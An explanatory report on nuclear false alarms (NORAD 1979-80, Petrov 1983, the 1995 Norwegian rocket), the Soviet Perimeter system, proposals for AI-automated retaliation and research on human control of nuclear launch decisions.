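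GAO's auditors found that NORAD's computer system, called 427M, was five years late. Eight contractors had worked on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had insisted on a standard military computer that was not designed to process data as it arrived. By 1978 NORAD had postponed 49 requirements for missile warning because the computers lacked capacity. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack. The auditors attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few checks in the software, not directly to these purchases, and judged that NORAD could have prevented the alarms.

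Replacing the system took longer than repairing it. In 1985 Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress that "false events have not stopped". He added in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that NORAD's computers still processed some data differently from those at the other three command posts, so two posts could receive the same signals and reach different assessments. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them. New computers would not be ready before 1992.

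### Artificial intelligence in missile warning

The United States is now modernising the warning system again, and its commanders want artificial intelligence (AI) to help. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, called AI "central" to the work, according to Saltini and colleagues. He wanted it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, and said that humans would still make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons.

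Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, for example to combine data from many sensors to confirm a threat sooner and reduce false alarms. They think such work is very probably under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the American nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories. Those laboratories do not run the warning system, however. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives more direct examples. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

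Agahi describes how AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, a refinement of what NORAD's system already did in 1980. Her suggestion that AI could look for signs of failing equipment is newer and better suited to the false warnings of this period. Such a program might have detected in June 1980 that the missile counts were changing at random while the sensors were reporting no launches.

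Sankaran wants an algorithm that produces arguments that an alarm is false, as a few officers have done, among them Stanislav Petrov on the Soviet side in 1983. He would train it on past false alarms, but the serious ones are few and had very different causes, and the next may resemble none of them. Klare (2020) points out in *'Skynet' Revisited* that there is also no real attack to learn from, so developers would have to use war games and simulations. The display of 9 November 1979 was itself a simulation, so a program trained on simulations to recognise an attack might have classified it as real.

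Klare also fears that automation bias could lead a hurried president to accept a computer's advice to retaliate. A system that had been right for years would be especially hard to doubt, so more accurate warning systems could produce fewer false alarms but leave people less able to recognise those that remain. The danger depends on whether AI adds an independent check or merges the existing ones. In 1979 and 1980 officers could check the processed data against the separate sensors. If one program combines all the data and officers see only its conclusion, they can no longer make the comparison that exposed both errors.

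Between 1960 and 1980, satellites lengthened the warning of an intercontinental attack, but plans to launch under attack then reserved most of the added time for getting the missiles out of their silos.

| Measure | 1960 | 1980 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 2 | 2 for warning; 3 for approving a prepared launch option | As in 1980, with AI under development for warning |
| Who could act on a warning | The president, or a senior commander who could not reach him, could order nuclear use | The president, and possibly some senior commanders in an emergency; a duty controller could start the bombers' engines | The president, for nuclear use |
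| Warning of an intercontinental attack | About 15 minutes | 25–30 minutes, of which the president might have 3–7 | Up to about 30 minutes |

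## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the report was false. On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. In popular accounts, nuclear war was minutes away both times. What is known of Moscow's launch procedure makes that doubtful, but the evidence is thin, and much of the evidence for 1983 comes from one man's memory.

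### How Oko looked for missiles

The satellites behind the 1983 alarm belonged to a system called Oko, or "eye". Each carried an infrared sensor and a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm wide. The MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Oko satellites looked at the Earth's edge, where a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. American warning satellites instead looked down on the whole face of the Earth.

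For this to work, the satellite had to be low in the sky as seen from the missile. If it stands at an angle *θ* above the horizon there, a line from the satellite through the missile clears the Earth only when the missile has climbed to a height of about

$$h = R\left(\frac{1}{\cos\theta}-1\right),$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. At 4 degrees the missile comes into view at a height of 16 km. At 12 degrees it has to reach about 140 km, by which time its engines have nearly finished burning. Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), the standard technical account, gives 12 degrees as roughly the limit.

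The satellites followed long, narrow orbits that ranged from about 600 km to 39,700 km above the Earth. A satellite moves slowest when it is farthest away, so each one spent most of its time high over the northern hemisphere, with the American missile fields at the edge of its view. It made two orbits a day and could watch the fields for about six hours, so four satellites could keep a continuous watch. The designers planned for up to nine, so that several could watch at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all.

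Western analysts usually explained these orbits by saying that Soviet sensors were not good enough to pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. Podvig accepts that as one reason and adds others. Soviet planners wanted to detect only missiles launched from American soil, because submarine missiles alone did not seriously threaten Soviet forces. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, could have looked down on the United States only from a position out of sight of ground stations in the Soviet Union. Early satellites also wore out in about two years, too soon to justify the more expensive launch into geostationary orbit.

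Of the 13 Oko satellites launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way. The armed forces put Oko on combat duty in 1982, with seven satellites working and software problems unresolved.

### Sunlight over Montana

The sideways view should have protected Oko from sunlight, because light that leaves a cloud at 12 degrees above the horizon passes through about five times as much air as light going straight up, and the air absorbs some of it. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that just after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, close to the autumn equinox, the Sun, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in line. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions,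 but high clouds over the base could have acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated reflection to the satellite, with little air above them to weaken it. As one cloud after another reflected sunlight to the satellite, the computer would have counted further launches.

They guessed that the clouds had caused the alarm. That guess fits Podvig's history, which attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections properly. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, programmers later rewrote the software to filter out reflections.

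In 1984 the Soviet Union also put a satellite into geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which gave it a second angle on the missile fields. Forden and colleagues think this was probably a response to the alarm. But Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981, for a newer type of satellite, so the alarm may only have hastened the move.

### What Petrov saw and what he did

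Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the ground station about 70 km from Moscow that controlled the satellites. His job was to register missile launches and report them up the chain of command. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and his instructions were to base his decision on the computer. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that each second he took left the leaders less time.

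Other specialists at the station told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. They were probably watching pictures from the smaller telescopes on the satellites, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel for the station's crew, although the BBC calls them satellite radar operators. Petrov regarded the specialists as a support service whose reports did not override the computer's warning.

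Some accounts, including that of Russia Matters, add that ground radars showed no attack. This could not have helped Petrov at first, because the radars would not yet have detected a real attack either. They gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, against about 30 from the satellites, so a real missile would have flown for about 15 minutes before they detected it. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

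He doubted the warning mainly because it showed so few missiles. He had learned to expect a massive American strike, and told interviewers that people "don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew that the system had flaws. It bothered him that the detection had passed all of the computer's 28 or 29 checks, because he was not sure that a real one could have done so in those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50.

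Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported the alarm, and the BBC's article contains both versions. In the fuller version, he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. This version is more credible, because the computer had probably already sent the alert to the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. Forden and colleagues infer from his account that officers there were calling him for more information. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew that he had been right.

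### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

Buchanan and Imbrie, in *Hitting the Books*, put the popular claim in its strongest form: for Petrov to report an attack "meant the beginning of nuclear war". This assumes that Soviet leaders would have fired as soon as their warning system told them to. Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), argues there that they would not have. He describes the procedure in most detail in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025):

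1. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff assessed the alarm. The computer might send a serious one to all of them at once.
2. The General Staff's duty officer connected the political and military leaders in a conference call.
3. If they agreed, they issued a "preliminary command". This made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, which missile units could not carry out in normal peacetime conditions.
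4. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decided whether to order a launch.

The General Secretary almost certainly could not give the order alone, whereas an American president could.

The Soviet Union considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. A government commission recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, and Soviet radars would detect an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. The planners could also accept losing most of their missiles. According to one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing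 to fire while an attack was still arriving, though not before the first warheads had exploded.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig himself edited in 2001, instead treats launching on warning as one of the main Soviet options. But it also describes a safeguard. The supreme commander could order a launch only after a formal "missile attack" signal, and when satellites detected launches, the warning system sent that signal only if radars confirmed them. In 1983 the radars would have found nothing, so the system would not have sent the signal. By either account, a launch required several other people and a second set of sensors to be wrong as well.

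If Petrov had endorsed the alarm, the most drastic likely result would therefore have been a preliminary command. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing one was not very high because it launched nothing. The command would still have removed a safeguard at a tense time and given a reserve command post conditional authority to fire if the leaders were lost, an arrangement connected with the Perimeter system. A second mistake, such as a false report of an explosion, would then have been much more dangerous.

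Petrov's call came about ten minutes before the radars could have shown whether an attack was under way. Until then the General Staff had a computer's alarm and little evidence against it, so the judgment of the officer closest to the data mattered a great deal. According to Podvig's project, nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and Petrov did not know either.

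A semi-official Russian history confirms that there was a serious false alarm but dates it to July 1983, probably in error. The alarm led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. Details such as the confidence level the computer reported, the five missiles and the words on the telephone come largely from interviews that Petrov gave years later. Podvig sees no reason to doubt him. Petrov's belief that his colleagues would have passed the alarm on as real is harder to assess, because he was guessing how other people would have behaved. He said that they were professional soldiers and that he alone on the team had a civilian education.

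### Would a more reliable system have been harder to disbelieve?

Petrov doubted Oko partly because it was new and faulty. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that another officer might have trusted it. If Oko had worked perfectly for twenty years, even Petrov might have believed its warning.

He would have had good reason. Suppose that real attacks occur on average *a* times a year, that the system always detects them, and that equally convincing false alarms occur *f* times a year. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

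$$P = \frac{a}{a+f}.$$

If the risk of attack is one in a thousand each year and there is one false alarm a year, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If better engineering cuts false alarms to one every thousand years, the chance rises to 50%. An officer is right to trust the better system more, but that trust also makes him more likely to believe a false alarm when one occurs.

The overall danger, however, depends on the number of false alarms in a year multiplied by the share that people believe. Suppose that half of all duty officers would have believed Oko in 1983. Complete trust could only double that share, so a system with fewer than half as many false alarms would still be safer. If Petrov was right that his colleagues would have believed the alarm anyway, greater reliability could have added almost nothing to their trust. The argument is therefore persuasive about a single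 alarm but weak against better sensors in general. It becomes much stronger if a government responds to a good record by removing other checks, such as the wait for radar confirmation, because each false alarm that people believe can then do more harm.

Petrov's recollections support both sides. "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms," he told TIME in 2015, which suggests that he felt pressure to trust it. Yet the reported certainty of the warning made him suspicious, because he knew how many checks a detection had to pass. An officer who knew less about the system might have taken the same certainty as proof. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had produced hundreds of false detections. Petrov would then have lost his best reason for doubt, the small number of missiles reported, but later safeguards would still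 have had to fail before a launch.

Russia's warning system declined badly in the 1990s, and in May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 left the country without satellite warning for almost four months. Podvig (2003) argued in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the decline did not make a mistaken launch more likely, because the armed forces knew how poor the system was and could give it less weight. He based this argument on Soviet plans and the system's known gaps, and had no observations of how officers treated its warnings.

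The logs of Serpukhov-15 would be better evidence. False alarms were common, so the logs could show whether other shifts rejected them as quickly as Petrov did, and whether officers rejected them more slowly after programmers fixed the software. However, Podvig reports that documents on Soviet accidents are almost non-existent. Unannounced drills could compare crews who had seen many errors with crews who had seen few. Laboratory experiments could vary how often a warning aid is wrong and count how many of its errors people catch.

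### The rocket from Andøya

Early on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was the largest research rocket ever launched from there, and it climbed to nearly 1,500 km on a path away from Russia. Forden writes that to Russian radar operators it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles would not have helped, because this kind of attack would begin with a single missile.

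A notice of the launch had gone out in advance. The usual account is that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy before reaching the radar crews, and their alarm suggests that this is right. Forden dismissed a later plan for a joint American and Russian warning centre because Pentagon officials admitted that in 1995 it would only have helped to deliver the notice. But if the notice did go astray, the Russians needed that help.

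The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase, called Cheget, is a portable terminal of the command system. According to Leonid Ryabikhin, only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have one. It lets them confer and, if they agree, send the preliminary command. Activating it therefore started a consultation, at the second of the five steps. Nothing in Forden's account indicates that the leaders went further.

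Forden nevertheless contends that Russia was briefly ready to attack the United States with its whole nuclear force, though his own evidence suggests otherwise. Russia still had a full set of Oko satellites, and Podvig's reconstruction of their orbits shows that they were covering the American missile fields when the rocket took off. Yeltsin's display must therefore have shown no massive launch. Oko could not detect missiles launched at sea, so it could not rule out a Trident, but it could show that no large attack from American soil was following. One missile could not have destroyed Russia's ability to retaliate, so its leaders had good reason to wait.

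Russian doctrine provides a better argument for taking the alarm seriously. The 2001 chapter on Russian nuclear operations reports that the doctrine allowed leaders to consider a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning system. An explosion that blinded the radars might have counted as such an attack. But the rocket would have had to explode first, and even then the doctrine permitted a strike without requiring one. The alarm was serious enough to involve the president, but a launch was probably still several decisions away.

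In 1983 the Oko satellite system gave a false warning of incoming missiles, and Petrov, an officer at the bottom of the chain of command, rejected it. This spared the leaders a decision under pressure, but he could also have dismissed a real attack. In 1995 the radars detected a real rocket, people misjudged what it was, and the question was passed up to the country's leaders. They could draw on more information than any radar crew had, but a head of state had to consider nuclear war because of a scientific experiment. In the first minutes of both alarms, the second type of sensor was of limited use, since radars could not yet detect missiles over Montana and Oko could not observe the Norwegian Sea.

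A change in policy may have left Russian leaders with less time to decide. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) described a procedure in which they could decide to launch after radars had confirmed an attack but before any warhead landed. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking, and an amendment in 2024 extended this to massed launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to leave opponents uncertain and that Russia would still wait for explosions before launching. If he is wrong, Russia has given up its strongest protection against a false alarm.

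| Measure | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 2: a computer reported an attack and people judged the report | 2: radars reported a rocket and people judged what it was |
| Most senior person known to have judged the alarm | A lieutenant colonel, though higher command posts had probably received it | The president |
| Who could order a launch | The General Secretary, almost certainly only with the agreement of military leaders | The president, in consultation with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff |
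| Time before the supposed attack arrived | Up to 30 minutes from the first satellite report; Petrov took less than 5 | About 17–22 minutes for a submarine missile fired at Moscow from the North Atlantic; less for one meant to blind the radars |
| Time available for a decision to retaliate | Until after the first explosions, if leaders followed the plan | The same, if the Soviet procedure still applied |

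## Automatic nuclear retaliation: Perimeter and the pledges against it

Perimeter is a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union tested it in November 1984 and put it on duty in 1985, and Russia may still operate it. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand", and some describe it as a doomsday machine that needs no people. In later accounts, a few officers stand between the sensors and the launch order, but the accounts differ on how much those officers could decide. Since 2022 several nuclear powers, but not Russia, have declared that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

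### The fear of a decapitating strike

A country can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive and somebody is alive to order their use. Silos and submarines protect the weapons, but a few warheads on the capital could kill everyone with the authority to fire them. Strategists call this decapitation. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the journalist David Hoffman's website, Soviet leaders feared decapitation from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards.

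In the 1980s Soviet leaders worried most about the Pershing II, an American missile based in West Germany. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay that draws heavily on Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), says the missile could have destroyed Moscow in six minutes, which is probably too short. By the formula used above for a missile fired from Cuba, a flight of 1,800 km takes about ten minutes. The Soviet early-warning satellites were watching the missile fields in the United States and would not have seen the launch, so the leaders would have had only part of those ten minutes to confer. But the Pershing II cannot explain why the Soviet Union began work on Perimeter, because that work started in 1974 and the first of the missiles reached Germany in late 1983.

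The leaders themselves were another reason for Perimeter. Beudot describes Brezhnev as terrified of having to order a retaliatory strike. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when the test took place, spent much of his time in power in hospital. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, praised it in 2009 because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," as he put it in an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

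Soviet planners also had a problem at the other end of the chain of command, where many officers who received a launch order during exercises telephoned headquarters to ask whether it was genuine. This habit was a safeguard in peacetime, but after a decapitating strike nobody at headquarters would be able to answer. Perimeter's designers solved the problem by having the system send the order directly to the missiles.

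### From activation to launch

The published accounts agree on the main steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the activating message contains part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory: tremors in the ground, flashes of light, radioactivity and sudden jumps in air pressure.
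3. Equipment tests whether the links to the General Staff and the political leaders still work. While they do, the decision stays with the leaders.
4. If the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a spherical bunker deep underground. They go through a checklist: somebody has switched the system on, contact with the leaders has gone, and the sensors indicate a nuclear attack.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. For about 30 minutes these fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order, and the nuclear missiles fire without any action by their crews.

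The first step amounts to predelegation with a time limit. Unlike American commanders with advance authority, the officers in the bunker apparently lacked part of the code until a crisis began, so the General Staff could keep its locks in place in normal times.

The last step removed the most people from the decision. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers with more than 6,400 warheads, and the crews of the modern types could no longer hesitate, ask questions or refuse. Blair writes that even truck-mounted missiles would have fired without their crews' consent.

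The accounts differ on details that an eyewitness would know. Beudot places the bunker in the Ural Mountains, while an account published by Daily Kos (2009) places it in a small town outside Moscow and gives the number of officers as "three or four". Blair says the activating message goes to a radio bunker 40 miles south of Moscow. Some of the accounts may describe different parts of the same network, but the differences are a reason not to rely on any one of them for such details.

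### How automatic was it?

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union launched a missile from the Kapustin Yar test site, near the Volga. About forty minutes later a heavy intercontinental missile, which NATO called the SS-18, left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites detected both launches, but *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes them as unexceptional and says analysts soon forgot them.

Blair explained the connection nine years later. The General Staff had sent its activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to the rocket at Kapustin Yar. A transmitter on that rocket relayed the order from space to the SS-18, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details.

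The test is good evidence that a command rocket could fire a distant missile. It provides little evidence about who or what would decide to launch the command rocket in a war, because in an exercise the sensors had no nuclear explosion to detect and the General Staff was still there. Blair relied on his interviews for that question, and reported that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated".

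Hoffman, who based his book on Soviet documents as well as interviews, gave the three duty officers a larger role. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes him as saying that they "would have to decide" whether to launch the command rockets. Yarynich agreed and regarded the officers as a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, because firing would be pointless "if half the globe is already wiped out".

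Some Soviet officials did describe an automatic system. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected interviews with former officers and defence officials for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, told them that the "Dead Hand" was one of two ways to trigger the command rockets, which made an automated launch of many missiles possible. His distinction explains part of the disagreement, because the command rockets launched the nuclear missiles automatically however they had been triggered themselves. A witness could therefore truthfully describe an automatic launch even if people had to launch the command rockets.

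The account in Daily Kos suggests another source of confusion. It says Soviet planners drew up a version without the men in the bunker, which it calls Dead Hand, but abandoned it because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to a computer. Officials who had seen only the plans could have described this version as if it had been built.

The evidence favours the view that Perimeter could not fire without people. Yarynich knew the system from the inside, and the small team Blair described fits his account if launching the rockets was one of the team's "mechanical procedures". But the evidence on both sides depends on what a few men remembered or chose to reveal, and Yarynich wanted people to think well of the system.

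The difference may also have mattered less in practice than it seems. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button" once the conditions on the checklist were met. These officers would have been cut off underground, with instruments indicating that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were probably dead. Petrov had doubted his computer in 1983 because he knew what a real attack should look like and could compare two kinds of evidence. The checklist covered only three conditions, and the officers had nobody to consult about anything else.

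### Perimeter today and the American rockets

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise Perimeter and keep it on constant alert. Later writers are more cautious. The War Zone reported in 2020 that Russia apparently still used it, but that few details were public. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form". The command rockets of the 1980s would have needed replacing by now, and better computers could have expanded or reduced the officers' role.

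The United States built command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which entered service in 1963, put radio transmitters on small rockets and, from the late 1960s, on modified Minuteman missiles. If an attack cut the ordinary lines, the Air Force could fire these rockets to broadcast a launch order to its forces. Somebody with authority still had to decide to send the order, and no sensor could trigger it. President George H. W. Bush's 1991 decision to relax the nuclear alert led to the system's retirement.

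The present-day American procedure for unresponsive Minuteman crews still requires a person to send a valid launch order, although it can look like a dead hand. Crews have to answer a prompt from the missile system every six hours. If they fail to answer within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept a launch order from someone aboard an airborne command post. The War Zone quotes a retired Air Force pilot who points out that no such aircraft is normally in the air to respond. Under Perimeter, by contrast, the leaders' silence was one of the conditions for launching.

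Blair nevertheless saw a close American counterpart in predelegation, which he described as having "less technical gadgetry" but spreading launch authority more widely.

### Did Perimeter make a mistaken launch less likely?

The case for Perimeter is that, like predelegation, it gave a leader less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because others could retaliate after his death. As Hoffman describes it, a leader who did not know whether missiles were coming could switch the system on and leave the decision to somebody who would know. If the warning was false, nothing would explode, so nobody would fire.

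A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, and *s* the chance that the country would still retaliate if the leader waited and the attack came. Suppose he thinks that failing to retaliate would be as bad as starting a war by mistake. He then has a reason to fire at once only if

$$p(1-s) > 1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{1}{2-s}.$$

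If the leader's death would make retaliation impossible (*s* = 0), he fires whenever he thinks an attack is more likely than not. Petrov put the odds in 1983 at 50–50, right at that threshold. If a system like Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation after the leader's death to 90% (*s* = 0.9), he waits unless he is at least 91% sure of an attack.

How much pressure Perimeter relieved depends on what the Soviet Union would have done without it. Beudot says it replaced a policy of launching on warning. But if Podvig is right that the leaders already planned to wait for the first explosions, they had less to gain from it. Perimeter would still have helped, because leaders would find it hard to keep to that plan when the first explosion might kill them.

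Slate repeats an objection from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, that a doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The objection is sound with regard to deterrence. Because Perimeter was secret, an American planner who thought a strike on Moscow would paralyse Soviet forces had no reason to reconsider. But Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders whether or not Washington knew about it, and Yarynich's remark about responsibility suggests that this mattered to them.

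Slate also raises the possibility that an accidental or terrorist explosion could set the system off. Two of the three safeguards in the checklist could fail together, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow would shake the ground and might also cut the links to the leadership. A launch would then depend on whether somebody had already switched the system on and on what the officers decided. Beudot describes Perimeter as permanently on alert, but in most accounts leaders activate it only in a crisis. If it is off until then, an accident on an ordinary day could not start a launch. But leaders would activate it when, as Blair points out, the danger of an accidental launch is greatest.

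The conditions also did not include who had attacked, which a leader would want to know. Perimeter's sensors could detect an explosion but could not identify the country responsible, and by the 1980s the Soviet Union feared China as well as the United States. President Johnson had changed his generals' instructions in 1968 so that they could retaliate against one country without attacking another. Blair describes Perimeter's response as a "massive salvo".

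Perimeter probably made a hasty decision by a frightened leader less likely, but it also created a new way for war to start, through a launch by officers in a bunker. The trade-off was worthwhile if leaders rarely switched the system on and the officers were free to refuse to launch, but no public evidence establishes either condition.

### Proposals for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two retired officers who worked in military research and education, proposed something similar for the United States. They argued that new Russian weapons could arrive so quickly or stealthily that a president would have no time to respond. They wanted the country to consider "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*), which they hoped would deter a surprise attack by making retaliation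 certain.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied by assessing the weapons one by one. Russia's Avangard, a manoeuvring glider launched on a missile, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary warhead, so it gives a president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can attack a port but cannot reach an inland target such as Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but that had been true for decades.

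He also doubted that a computer could judge a nuclear attack. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. O'Brien answered that Go players can see every stone on the board, whereas an enemy preparing for war would feed false information to American sensors and then start destroying them. He argued that a computer designed to act when data stopped arriving could not easily tell an attack on its sensors from a nuclear strike on the country.

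O'Brien did see a use for artificial intelligence as an aid to the people making decisions. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. He argued that software that made such connections would be valuable.

His most important point is that the United States already has missile submarines at sea that a surprise attack cannot easily find. These weapons are safe without an automatic system, so it would protect only the order to retaliate. O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to protect the order, such as more mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or a sealed letter aboard each submarine with instructions for use if the government is destroyed. The letters would also delegate the decision, but to a captain who could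 think about it for days. Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated their proposal, but The War Zone found no sign that the armed forces were pursuing it.

### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack on the United States, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader who makes it can always change his mind. A leader who hands the decision to a computer, which would not hold back to save itself, might convince his opponents that he can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away his steering wheel.

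They tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch the attack, and in the other Russian artificial intelligence would launch it automatically on detecting NATO's missiles or aircraft. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

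The first two experiments used members of the public and the third used members of parliament (MPs). The figures compare the automated threat with the one that left Putin in charge.

| | First public experiment | Second public experiment | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person judged one of the two threats | The same, with milder wording | Each MP judged both, in random order |
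| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | Support about 9 percentage points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, no significant difference |

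The first experiment told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second left that sentence out because a real system might include a way to override the computer. With this milder wording, the effect on willingness to defy Russia became too uncertain to count as a finding.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they thought the automated threat was no more likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have felt that computer control gave them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

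*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, reports the same three experiments and adds a comparison with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat with Putin in charge lowered MPs' willingness to act by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat lowered it by another 0.18 points, so making the threat explicit had about twice as much effect on these MPs as automating it.

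In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that, in these studies, automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The second confirmed the effect on credibility, and among the MPs, only the effect on willingness to back down appeared.

A survey also cannot fully reproduce a crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to consider whether Russia was bluffing. The imagined machine would start a nuclear war in response to conventional weapons, and the threat would work only if everyone knew about it, while the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and meant it to answer a nuclear attack that had already happened. The results therefore explain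 little about why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, but they suggest why another government might be tempted to build a more dangerous system.

### Pledges of human control

The United States made its pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a government statement of nuclear policy. It promises that a person will stay in the loop for every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House while officials were drafting the review, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested such a promise in 2021 and that Defense Department officials found the idea strange. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had more important things to argue about.

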